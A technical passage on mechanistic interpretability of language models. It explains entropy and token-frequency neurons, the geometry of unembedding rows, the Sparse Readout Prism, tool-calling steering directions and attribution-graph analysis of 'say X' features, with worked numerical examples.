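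That version was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86 in the original. The loss of the entropy neurons probably explains only part of this, as Baroni and colleagues acknowledge, because every layer had to adapt to unnormalised inputs. Ordinary fine-tuning with LayerNorm in place also weakened the neurons' effect but didn't remove it.

The same work shows that using a frozen scale can also give misleading results for other components. In GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues compared each attention head's direct logit attribution with the change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output and recalculated the final normalisation. On average, the two differed by 49% of the size of the change. The 100 random neurons in the earlier study did not have this problem, perhaps because a head usually writes a much longer vector than a neuron.

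### Entropy neurons in newer models

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, looked for entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B, Phi-1.5, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. In Llama-3-8B, some neurons with a high ρ and weak projections had smaller weights than other neurons, so large weights are not a reliable sign of an entropy neuron. The edge of the near-null space is also uncertain. Tighidet and colleagues used 40 dimensions for GPT-2, whereas Stolfo and colleagues used 12. For each of the other four models, they used exactly 2.34% of the dimensions, so they seem to have applied a fixed rule rather than located the drop in each model separately.

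Tighidet and colleagues gave models false statements to copy, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". Phi-1.5 normally output "English", but after mean ablation of 12 entropy neurons it output "Japanese". They conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context. However, the ablation changed whether the answer came from memory, the context or neither in only 0.1% to 1% of cases, depending on the model. It caused more switches from memory to context than random ablations did in only two models, Phi-1.5 and Mistral-7B.

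Changing the scale also can't explain the switches in Llama and Mistral. The models always chose the most likely token, and in an RMSNorm model dividing all the logits by the same number leaves that token unchanged. The answers must have changed through the neurons' remaining direct effects, which can become large at unusual activations. When the researchers set the Llama neurons to extremely high values instead of their means, 99.5% of the answers changed category.

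### Token frequency neurons

A model can also become less confident by moving its prediction towards the general frequency of each token in its training text. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that do this in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, and named them token frequency neurons. Such a neuron adds to each token's logit an amount roughly proportional to the logarithm of the token's frequency:

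Δlogit_t ≈ c · log p_freq(t)

If "the" is 1,000 times as common as "walrus", c = 0.1 doubles the odds of "the" against "walrus", and c = −0.1 halves them. Unlike entropy neurons, these neurons act directly on the logits and can change the tokens' ranking.

Stolfo and colleagues tested whether neurons act through token frequency by ablating each one and then restoring the logits' original component along the centred log-frequency vector. If restoring this component undid much of the ablation's effect on loss, the neuron had been acting through token frequency.

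The sign of c can be misleading. Neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia-410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, but on average it moves the prediction closer to the token frequencies. This is possible because the model tends to overpredict common tokens. If a common and a rare token have frequencies of 0.6 and 0.4 but the model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, lowering the common token's probability brings the prediction closer to the frequencies.

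*Emergent Specialization* (2025) uses similar ablations on rare English words. It describes a small group of neurons that have a large influence on these words. Some of the neurons promote rare tokens and others suppress them.

#### A frequency direction in newer models

Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, looked for token frequency in the unembedding matrix itself. They used least squares to find the single direction d whose logits W_U d best match the tokens' log frequencies. In 14 Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models with up to 405 billion parameters, this direction explained 75% to 92% of the variance in log frequency among the more common tokens. They then split the normalised final vector y into two perpendicular parts:

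y = λd + y_context

In this split, λ is the exponent on token frequency in the model's prediction. It was high at the start of a passage and fell as the coherent context grew longer, but it stayed high when the researchers shuffled the tokens. After about 250 tokens, λ averaged 0.86 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.17 in Llama-3.1-8B, and it was slightly negative in Llama-3.1-70B. When the researchers raised λ in Llama-3.2-3B, the prediction moved steadily closer to the token frequencies. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect on the distance between the two.

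Liu and colleagues argue that token frequency neurons are just neurons that write along d. They derive this from the algebra but don't test it on any such neurons. They also claim that lowering λ moves the prediction away from the token frequencies, but neuron 417 appears to be a counterexample. The two parts of y are perpendicular in the residual stream, but their logits needn't be, so y_context can also raise the logits of common tokens. If the prediction then gives common tokens too much probability, lowering λ can bring it closer to the token frequencies.

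### Dense SAE features

Sparse autoencoders also learn features that read from the near-null space. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied dense features, which are active on more than 10% of tokens and which many researchers had suspected were training artefacts. In the last layer of Gemma-2-2B, they looked for features whose encoder vectors had more than 0.2 of their length in the unembedding's ten weakest directions. Only 0.4% of all features met this threshold, but they made up 40% of the dense ones. Their top projected tokens were mostly unreadable and had rarely appeared in training.

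Dense features often come in pairs with nearly opposite write vectors. Since SAE activations are never negative, an SAE needs two features to represent movement in both directions along one line. The combined activation of one such pair correlated strongly with the entropy of the model's output. When Sun and colleagues removed the information along this line, the entropy fell, but it fell much less when they also froze the normalisation scale, which matches the mechanism of entropy neurons.

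Other features in the group had almost no effect on entropy, so lying in the near-null space isn't enough to make a feature change confidence. One reason may be that Sun and colleagues selected features by their encoder vectors, which determine what a feature reads, while its write vector determines whether it can lengthen the residual vector without affecting the logits. Some of these features may also track other signals, such as one that makes attention heads focus on the first token.

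### Recognising these features in practice

The search is most reliable in the last layer, because a feature in an earlier layer may write into the near-null space to pass information to later layers. Those layers can read these directions even though the unembedding maps them to nearly zero.

A researcher can start by computing ρ for each write vector at several values of k and comparing it with the random value √(k/d). They can then check how much the feature's contribution to the residual stream varies on ordinary text, since a small or constant contribution can't regulate confidence. Finally, they can ablate the feature twice, once with the scale free and once with it frozen, and compare the effects with those of ablating features whose contributions are equally large.

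| | Entropy feature | Token frequency feature | Feature for particular tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct projection | Near zero for all tokens | Follows log frequency | Large for certain tokens |
| Effect with the scale frozen | Mostly disappears | Mostly remains | Mostly remains |
| Order of the tokens | Mostly unchanged | Common tokens move against rare ones | Certain tokens move up or down |

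These tests concern token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) points out that the tests don't explain how a model computes the confidence expressed in words, such as "I'm 90% sure".

Entropy features don't meet the definition of an output feature, because the same feature makes "hair" less likely when "hair" is the leading candidate and more likely when it is far behind. A token frequency feature does count as a very broad output feature, closer to a partition neuron, because it consistently moves common tokens one way and rare tokens the other. A list of everything that affects a model's output should still include entropy features, under a separate label, because a search based only on direct projection will miss them.

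## How tokens and categories are arranged in the unembedding matrix

A write vector promotes tokens through its dot products with the rows of the unembedding matrix, so the arrangement of those rows limits which tokens a feature can promote. If two tokens have similar rows, a feature that raises one will usually raise the other.

### Aiming at a token, a word or a category

In this example, the residual stream has three dimensions and the vocabulary has four tokens. The rows of the unembedding matrix are "cat" (2, 1, 0), "Cat" (2, 1, 1), "dog" (2, −1, 0) and "Paris" (0, 0, 1). The first coordinate is large for animals, the second separates cats from dogs, and the third marks a capital letter. The table shows how much each write vector adds to each token's score.

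| Write vector | "cat" | "Cat" | "dog" | "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0), the row of "cat" | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (−1, 2, −4) | 0 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

Writing the first vector, the row of "cat", raises the logit of "Cat" as much as that of "cat", and the logit of "dog" more than half as much. The second vector promotes both spellings of "cat" because it uses the component that they share and "dog" lacks. The third promotes the animals equally because it uses the component that all three animal rows share.

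For a category in general, let m be the average of its members' rows and μ the average of all rows. A write vector d raises the members above the vocabulary average by

(m − μ) · d

on average. If m equals μ, no write vector can promote the category as a whole. To raise the members evenly, d must also avoid the directions in which they differ from each other.

The last vector in the table promotes "cat" alone. It leaves the logit of "cat" unchanged and lowers the others by 4, which has the same effect on the probabilities as raising that logit by 4. The vector is perpendicular to the row of "cat", so the best vector for promoting a token doesn't have to point towards that token's row.

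Exact isolation works here only because the vocabulary is tiny. To isolate one of V tokens, the scores of the other V − 1 tokens under d must be equal, which imposes V − 2 conditions. With four tokens, there are two conditions on three numbers, so a solution exists. A fifth token, "kitten", with the row (2, 0.5, 0), adds a third condition, and only the zero vector satisfies all three. In GPT-2 Small, a write vector has 768 numbers and would have to satisfy 50,255 conditions. Unless the rows happen to make almost all of these conditions redundant, every feature that promotes one token also changes the scores of other tokens relative to each other.

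"Kitten" also can never have a higher logit than both "cat" and "dog", whatever vector the layers produce. Its row is three quarters of the "cat" row plus one quarter of the "dog" row, so its logit is always the same weighted average of their logits.

### What real rows have in common

In real models, a row's closest neighbours are mostly other forms of the same word. In Qwen3.5-2B, He and colleagues took the difference between the rows of "bug" and "insect" and ranked the other rows by their cosine with it. The top five were variants such as "Bug", "bugs" and "BUG", with cosines of 0.34 to 0.49. Words for the software meaning, such as "debug", "glitch" and "flaw", had cosines about half as large as the highest. This is why the top tokens in a direct projection often include several spellings of one word. To promote "hair" but not "Hair", a feature has to write along the small difference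 between their rows.

Rows also contain information about categories. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 categories, such as nouns for animals, from WordNet, a database of word meanings. For each category, a linear classifier was trained on two thirds of the rows and tested on the rest. In the Pythia models, the categories became decodable between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. A linear classifier scores each row by its dot product with one vector, so if the classifier works, that vector is also a write vector that tends to raise the category's members above other tokens.

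Training helps explain these shared components. Each training example pulls the correct next token's row towards the current hidden state and pushes all other rows away from it. The rows of tokens that follow similar contexts are therefore pulled in similar directions.

The rows of the unembedding matrix change so much early in training that the same hidden state can give different tokens the higher logit, depending on which checkpoint's matrix is used. After "The keys to the cabinet", the final hidden state of Pythia-1B at step 1,000 gives "is" a higher logit than "are" when multiplied by that checkpoint's own matrix. When the same hidden state is multiplied by the finished model's matrix, "are" gets the higher logit. Projecting a feature through the finished matrix therefore doesn't show what the feature did at an earlier checkpoint.

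### Why cosine similarity can mislead

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) defines a concept by pairs of words that differ in only one respect, such as "king" and "queen" or "actor" and "actress". If the model represents the concept linearly, subtracting one word's unembedding row from the other's should give roughly the same direction for every pair. In LLaMA-2-7B, this was true for 26 of 27 concepts, including plurals, verb endings and translation from English to French. The exception was the relation between a thing and one of its parts, such as a bus and its seats.

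To say whether two such directions are related, researchers usually compute their cosine. But training on next-token prediction doesn't determine the cosines between rows. For any invertible matrix A, replace every row u by Au and every final hidden state y by A⁻ᵀy, the inverse transpose of A times y. Each logit stays the same:

(A⁻ᵀy) · (Au) = y · u

For example, the unembedding rows (2, 0) and (0, 2) have a cosine of 0. If A has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the unembedding rows become (2, 0) and (2, 2), with a cosine of 0.71. The hidden state (3, 1) becomes (3, −2), and the two logits are still 6 and 2.

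The change of coordinates alters the lengths of rows and write vectors, so it affects cosines between two rows and cosines between a write vector and a row. Direct projection scores stay the same because they are dot products between a hidden-state vector and a row. A list of tokens ranked by cosine can be easier to read, but it depends partly on coordinates that the predictions don't fix. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues more broadly that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same.

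In practice, weight decay, initialisation and the final normalisation may still favour some coordinates. Park and colleagues were surprised that ordinary dot products worked fairly well in LLaMA-2. Dot products did not capture meaning in Gemma-2B, and the researchers suspect this is related to the model's tied weights.

#### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues choose a measure under which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are perpendicular. They assume that if someone picks a token at random from the vocabulary, its value on one such concept reveals nothing about its value on the other. This leads to a dot product corrected by the covariance of the rows:

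⟨g, z⟩ = gᵀ Cov(u)⁻¹ z

The causal inner product is the ordinary dot product after rescaling the rows so that they vary equally in every direction. The assumption behind it doesn't determine this formula uniquely, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing it over others in the same family.

The correction also changes which write vector to use. Suppose the rows are "king" (0, 0), "queen" (1, 0), "roi" (French for king; 1, 1) and "reine" (French for queen; 2, 1). The gender difference is (1, 0). Writing it gives scores of 0, 1, 1 and 2, so it raises "queen" above "king" but also raises each French word above its English equivalent. Multiplying it by the inverse covariance gives a vector along (1, −1), with scores of 0, 1, 0 and 1, which differ by gender but not by language.

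Park and colleagues tested such vectors in LLaMA-2. After "Long live the", adding enough of the corrected gender vector made "queen" the top prediction and pushed "king" out of the top five. In similar contexts, the vector raised the odds of "queen" against "king" without changing the odds of "King" against "king". They added the vector to the final hidden state, so the test did not cover features that act through later layers.

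The same correction comes closest to isolating a single token. Among all write vectors, Cov(u)⁻¹(u_t − μ) raises token t's score furthest above the vocabulary average, relative to the spread it creates across all tokens' scores.

### Are categories and hierarchies visible as shapes?

Some categories, such as "animal", have no natural opposite, so word pairs can't define them. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to these categories. According to the paper's conference slides, the theory predicts that every animal token has the same dot product with the "animal" vector in the corrected coordinates. The vector (1, 0, 0) in the first example has this property. A set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, then forms a polytope, a solid with one corner for each alternative. For a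 hierarchy, the theory predicts that the "animal" vector is perpendicular to the difference between the "mammal" and "animal" vectors. A feature could then change which kind of animal the model favours without changing how strongly it favours animals. The researchers tested the theory on more than 900 WordNet concepts.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, reports that the same polytopes and right angles appear almost everywhere, including where they should not. Right angles can arise by chance if category vectors are averages of rows. Suppose the rows are independent random vectors with mean zero and expected squared length L. The average of n rows has an expected squared length of L/n, and its expected dot product with the average of any subset of those rows is also L/n. The difference between the two averages is therefore perpendicular,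 in expectation, to the average of all n rows, even though the tokens have no meaning. Polytopes can arise by chance too, since four random vectors in a high-dimensional space form a tetrahedron.

These shapes are weak evidence for a meaningful hierarchy unless real categories show them more clearly than random sets of tokens nested in the same way. The evidence from classifiers is stronger because they are tested on tokens that weren't used to train them. The method also needs concepts that correspond to single tokens, so it can't represent the fact that Babe Ruth was a baseball player, as *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out.

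### Sparse Readout Prism, step by step

Sparse Readout Prism uses a sparse autoencoder to learn the components that rows of the unembedding matrix share, rather than testing categories chosen in advance. He et al. developed it to explain the scores that lenses produce, but it works for any logits. The method has four steps.

1. Subtract the average row μ from every row and divide each result by its length.

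2. Train a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct these vectors, allowing each at most k active features. The main version uses k = 256 and a dictionary 32 times as wide as the residual stream. An extra penalty discourages errors in the logit of the model's top token on sample text.

3. Restore the original lengths, so that each row becomes

u_t = μ + Σ z_t,i f_i + r_t

f_i is the direction of feature i, z_t,i is how much of it token t uses, and r_t is whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

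4. Take the normalised final vector y and two tokens A and B. Their logit difference is then

y · (u_A − u_B) = Σ (z_A,i − z_B,i)(y · f_i) + y · (r_A − r_B)

Each term in the sum is one feature's contribution in logits. The last term is the residual, and μ cancels.

After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", Qwen3.5-2B scores "bug" 20.37 logits above "insect". The feature contributions add up to 20.43, leaving a residual of −0.06. The largest contributions come from features whose tokens include "defect", "crash" and "debug". Contributions plus residual always equal the logit difference because the residual is defined as the remainder, so only the residual's size is evidence that the explanation is accurate.

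The row of "bug" also contains features for mosquitoes, bees and beetles. After "The child watched a tiny crawling", these features help rank "bug" above "error". The amounts z are the same on every prompt and only y · f_i changes, so a single row can serve several meanings.

Other rows are similarly readable combinations of features. In Ministral-3-8B, the row for "Paris" combines features for France, major cities and the spelling "par". The row for "Wednesday" includes a feature for weekdays and another for the number three. For 12 of the 19 weekday and month names, the feature for the name's position in the week or year ranked above those for other numbers.

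### How accurate are the reconstructions?

He and colleagues compared the method with six simpler ones, such as rebuilding a row from its nearest neighbours, on 8,009 logit differences. A reconstruction counts as "covered" if, without the residual, it favours the right token and its error is less than half the true difference.

| Model | Sparse Readout Prism | Best simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 75.4% | 66.5% |
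| Qwen3.5-2B | 78.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 81.2% | 63.9% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 77.7% | 64.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 71.6% | 57.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 75.1% | 62.4% |

The advantage is clear, but the threshold is lenient. A true difference of 4 logits that the features reconstruct as 2.1 counts as covered, even though this changes the odds from 55:1 to 8:1. Coverage also depends on the size of the logit difference. It was 23% for the closest pairs of tokens and 97% for the most widely separated, while the average error stayed at about 0.7 logits. The method is therefore least reliable when the model gives the two tokens nearly equal probabilities.

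A reconstructed unembedding matrix can also change the model's top prediction even when it ranks most selected pairs of tokens correctly. He et al. replaced each model's unembedding matrix with its reconstruction and checked whether the top token stayed the same. For Gemma-4-E2B, it stayed the same in only 33% of cases, although the reconstruction captured 83% of the variance in the rows and favoured the right token in 91% of selected pairs. A smaller dictionary for the same model captured only 71% of the variance but preserved the top token in 62% of cases. Accuracy is probably higher on pairs because the top token has to outscore the entire vocabulary, so badly overestimating one other token's score is enough to displace it. With the main settings, the other seven models kept the same top token in 74% to 90% of cases.

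To test whether the row features separate meanings, He and colleagues used sentences in which annotators had labelled the sense of an ambiguous word. For each sense, they picked the eight features whose contributions best distinguished it in training sentences. On new sentences, these features identified the right sense with a balanced accuracy of 89.9% in Qwen3.5-2B, 92.3% in Qwen3.5-9B and 79.8% in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Shuffling the training labels lowered this to about 41%. A simple classifier given the whole hidden state did better, at 92% to 97%. The row features therefore keep most of the hidden state's information about word sense, in a readable form.

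These row features also linked "London" to its Chinese translation when lenses fitted on English and Chinese text disagreed. In such cases in Qwen3.5-9B, the lenses' full sets of contributions had an average cosine of 0.54, and 0.44 without the dominant features, so the overlap wasn't limited to the largest contributor. Two different top-ranked tokens can therefore reflect largely the same component of the unembedding.

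A feature's contribution differs somewhat from the effect of removing it, because the directions overlap. When He and colleagues removed single directions from the final hidden state, the logit differences in the Qwen3.5 models fell by 1.3 to 1.7 times the contributions. In the other three models, the factor was close to 1.

### Row features and activation features

Row features describe what tokens have in common as outputs. They can explain why a given hidden state favours one token over another, but not which computation produced that state. Features learned from activations show what is active on a piece of text, and researchers can trace them back to earlier layers or remove them to see what changes. They can also represent things that have little direct effect on the logits, such as directions in the unembedding's near-null space, which a dictionary learned from the rows is unlikely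 to include.

The two can work together. If an activation feature writes a·d and the normalisation divides by s, row feature i passes on

(a/s)(z_A,i − z_B,i)(f_i · d)

to the difference between tokens A and B. A researcher could use this to summarise a write vector by the row features it engages instead of by a list of tokens. The summary might be clearer for a feature that promotes a broad category with many spellings.

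He et al. contrast the two kinds of dictionary but don't test whether their features match. The closest evidence comes from Cho et al., who compared single-token features with token embeddings. However, they mostly studied models with tied embedding and unembedding matrices, and they compared features with individual rows, not with components that rows share.

Cosines between write vectors and row features depend on the choice of coordinates, so it would be better to test for a match by comparing the token scores of a write vector with the amounts z of a row feature. The test would also need a second row dictionary as a benchmark, because dictionaries vary between training runs and a failure to match might reflect that variation. In Qwen3.5-2B, matched features from two runs of the larger dictionary had an average cosine of only about 0.3, although a new run recovered 72% to 75% of the tokens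 that two earlier runs had agreed on.

### How much of a steering direction points at the output?

*Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how models choose among external tools, such as one that looks up the weather. A model chooses a tool by writing its name. For each tool, the researchers averaged the hidden states at the end of two or three example requests. They subtracted one tool's average from another's to get a steering direction, which they added to the hidden state for a new request.

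They then split each direction into a part along the target tool's output direction and a perpendicular remainder. The output direction is the unembedding row of the first token in the tool's name, scaled by the normalisation gains. The part along it was only 7% to 17% as long as the whole direction. The table shows, for 30 pairs of tools, how often adding each part at the last layer switched the call to the target tool.

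| Vector added | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole direction | 97% | 93% | 77% |
| Output-aligned part, original length | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Output-aligned part, stretched to full length | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Remainder, stretched to full length | 17% | 0% | 17% |

The stretched part switches the call largely because a vector along a token's own row raises that token's logit more than any other vector of the same length, and no layers remain that could counteract it. The output-aligned part is enough to switch the call when a researcher makes it 6 to 14 times longer. At its original length it almost never did, so the result doesn't establish that this part produces the whole effect at that length.

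At the last layer, the whole direction probably works because its parts combine. The remainder can't raise the target's logit directly, but it can lower the logits of competing tools, just as (−1, 2, −4) promotes "cat" despite being perpendicular to its row. When Wu and colleagues removed the components along all 15 tools' output directions, the effect almost disappeared at the last layer but changed little in the middle layers. The next table gives the number of successful switches out of 210 pairs, with the shortened direction rescaled to its original length.

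| Model | Middle layer, whole | Middle layer, components removed | Last layer, whole | Last layer, components removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 91 | 91 | 120 | 1 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 122 | 112 | 148 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 52 | 126 | 0 |

In the middle layers, a direction can change which tool name the model writes even if its direct projection favours none of the names. Later layers must convert the rest of the direction into a preference for the target's name. The share of 7% to 17% is a poor measure of this influence, partly because it is a ratio of lengths and so depends on the choice of coordinates.

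The results don't show that the middle layers represent the choice of tool separately from its name. The remainder could be an earlier form of the instruction to write that name, in a direction that later layers convert to the direction of the token's unembedding row. Removing the target's Jacobian lens vector at the middle layer, instead of its unembedding row, would test this.

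## "Say X" features in a traced computation

Direct projection, amplification and ablation show how a "say X" feature affects the output, but not what activated the feature. An attribution graph traces both for a single prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the most likely output tokens, and its edges measure how much each node contributes to another. Ameisen and colleagues published the method in March 2025. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model.

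### Building the graph

In an ordinary transformer, one feature's effect on another depends on everything else that is active, because attention, normalisation and the MLPs are all nonlinear. Ameisen and colleagues remove most of this nonlinearity for one prompt. They replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature has a separate write vector for each layer it contributes to, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. They also add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct. The error nodes make the resulting model match the original exactly on that prompt, so the match doesn't show that both models reach the answer in the same way.

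The edge from feature s to target t is then the feature's activation times a fixed weight:

A(s→t) = a_s Σ_ℓ r_t · (J_ℓ d_ℓ)

Here d_ℓ is the vector that the feature writes at layer ℓ, and r_t is the target's encoder vector or, for a logit, the token's unembedding row. J_ℓ describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention heads carry the vector to the target. Unlike the matrix in the Jacobian lens, J_ℓ is specific to one prompt and leaves out paths through later MLPs.

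For example, suppose a "say DAG" feature has an activation of 2, and the vectors it writes at three layers raise the logit of "DAG" by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 per unit of activation. Its edge to the logit is 2 × (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3) = 2.4. This is the feature's direct effect in that context, plus any effect that passes through attention heads with their patterns frozen.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the edges' absolute values, scale each node's inputs to sum to 1, and add up paths of every length. If A is now the matrix of scaled edges, the total is

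B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Pruning keeps the most influential nodes, which by default together account for about 80% of the total influence on the output. For one acronym prompt, this left 55 nodes, while keeping 95% of the influence left 236. Because the calculation ignores signs, a node that suppresses the answer can rank as high as one that promotes it.

### Completing an acronym

An 18-layer research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In its graph, features active on "Digital" feed features for saying D as the next letter, and features for "Analytics" and "Group" feed features for saying A and G in the right places. These letter features feed a "say DAG" feature, partly through features for saying "DA" followed by another letter. The word features also have edges to the logit that go through attention heads but not through another MLP. Other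 features represent being inside an acronym that has already begun with N.

Three of the features on "Digital" respond to the word in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues group them because only the word's first letter matters on this prompt. "National" has almost no influence in the graph, perhaps because it mainly affects where the attention heads attend.

To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of every activation in a group of features. Reversing a word's features lowered the activations of the matching letter features, and reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" lowered those of the "DA" group. Reversing the group for A in second place barely changed the answer, but multiplying its activation by −5 changed it. The reversal had little effect partly because that group contains one feature, compared with six for D, and acts on the answer through the "DA" group.

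Some of these confirmations were nearly guaranteed, because the researchers also froze the attention patterns during the interventions, so the effect of one feature on the next follows from almost the same dot product as the edge between them. A better test is whether the change continues through further steps, for example from "Analytics" to the letter features and then to the logit. In a version of this test, the effect of the "Analytics" features on "DAG" shrank when the researchers also held fixed the late layers that contain the letter features, as expected if the "Analytics" features work through them.

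### Labelling a feature, and refuting the label

Ameisen and colleagues label a feature using the text that activates it, the tokens in its direct projection and its connections in the graph. A "say DAG" feature should peak just before "DAG", have "DAG" near the top of its projection, and receive input from the letter features. If it peaks on "DAG" itself, it may only record that the word has appeared. If amplifying it makes every acronym more likely, "say an acronym" is a better label.

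A stricter test is whether the feature is active whenever the model is about to produce the token. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. The apparently single "say during" feature was a family of features, each active in some of the contexts where the word comes next, and larger dictionaries split the concept more finely.

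The text that activates a feature can also lead a researcher to mistake a step in a computation for its result. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought one arithmetic feature represented sums ending in 5, because a 5 tended to follow. Plotting its activation across 10,000 additions showed that it represents adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. This makes a 5 likely to follow, but the feature doesn't activate for other pairs of digits that also give a 5.

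Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes the opposite problem in GPT-2 Small, on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". One feature directly promotes high numbers whatever the starting year is, so it can promote 62 even when the war began in 1790. It fires before the later years in lists of dates, which suggests that it promotes years after the starting year, but "say a large number" describes its direct effect better. Other features must supply the comparison with the starting year.

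Automatic labelling has started to use the tokens a feature promotes as well as the words that activate it. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) introduced a method that includes a feature's top projected tokens and is better at recognising "say X" features. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a model labelled one feature "say capital city". It fires on words such as "in", "from" and "the" before place names, and promotes "Washington", "Beijing" and "Canberra". The activating words alone would have suggested a feature for prepositions and articles.

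### Promoting a capital and promoting Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In Lindsey and colleagues' graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. Both paths lead to "say Austin". A shortcut that skips the intermediate step also contributes.

When the researchers inhibited the "Dallas" group, activity in the "Texas" and "say Austin" groups fell but "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model named something that wasn't a capital. They then took "California" features from the same question about Oakland, activated them on the Dallas prompt and inhibited the "Texas" features. The model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps sometimes needed stronger activation when the replacement wasn't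 a US state.

"Say a capital" promotes a category, while "say Austin" promotes one member of it. In this invented example, "say a capital" adds 4 to the logit of each capital, "say Austin" adds 3 to the logit of "Austin", and the "Texas" features add 2 to the logit of "Texas". Intervening on one group of features leaves the other groups unchanged.

| Intervention | "Austin" | "Sacramento" | "Texas" |
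|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Remove "say Austin" | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Remove "say a capital" | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Reverse "say a capital" | −1 | −4 | 2 |

Removing "say Austin" leaves the capitals tied. Removing "say a capital" lowers "Austin" more, but "Austin" still ranks first. "Texas" becomes the top output only when the intervention reverses the category features. Both Anthropic studies often had to set activations to negative multiples to change an answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because their features only partly capture the mechanisms, so a successful reversal doesn't show that removing the features would have been enough.

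#### The Dallas case in open models

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for making these graphs, and reproduced the swap in Gemma-2 2B. They multiplied the activations of the "Texas" features by −4 and the "California" features by 10. On a slightly reworded prompt, the probability of "Austin" fell from 0.441 to below 0.09, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 0.303. They report only one prompt and no comparison with unrelated features, so the result shows that the swap can work but not how reliably.

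Their hand-made graph contains 22 features. It has a group called "capital cities / say a capital city" but none called "say Austin". For the same prompt, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) counted 1,182 features above its influence threshold, so the hand-made graph contains less than 2% of them.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the Dallas question through the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, without a transcoder. They found 257 influential neurons, chose 23 with meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into the same kinds of groups as in Haiku. Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model output the capitals of other states.

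The researchers also steered a single "say a capital" neuron across 50 similar questions, and in most of them they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron's automatic description mentions only its input, the word "is" in text about state capitals, so the evidence for the "say" label comes from steering. The result also shows that a single neuron can be a category feature, without dictionary training.

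A group's name is a poor guide to its importance. *ADAG* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, forms and labels the groups automatically. On the Austin prompt, steering a group labelled "state capital names" left the probability of "Austin" at 100%, while steering one labelled "Austin Dallas capital" lowered it to 2.6%.

### Preparing a word to be said later

A "say Austin" feature acts when "Austin" is the next token. Lindsey and colleagues also found features that affect a word several tokens ahead. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. These features received input from features for the rhyme and fed "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line.

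The planned-word features also influenced earlier words in the line. The "rabbit" features activated features for making a comparison, which contributed to the word "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model chose wording that led to "habit". They also suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a "green" feature from another poem, at one position at a time. This changed the final word only when they did it at the line break. In 25 other poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with the injected word 70% of the time.

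The "green" feature also activates on the word "green" in ordinary text, so looking only at the text that activates it would suggest that it is an input feature. In one published example, the model's output ends in "a timid hare" when the "rabbit" feature is injected, which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

#### Small models and rhyme

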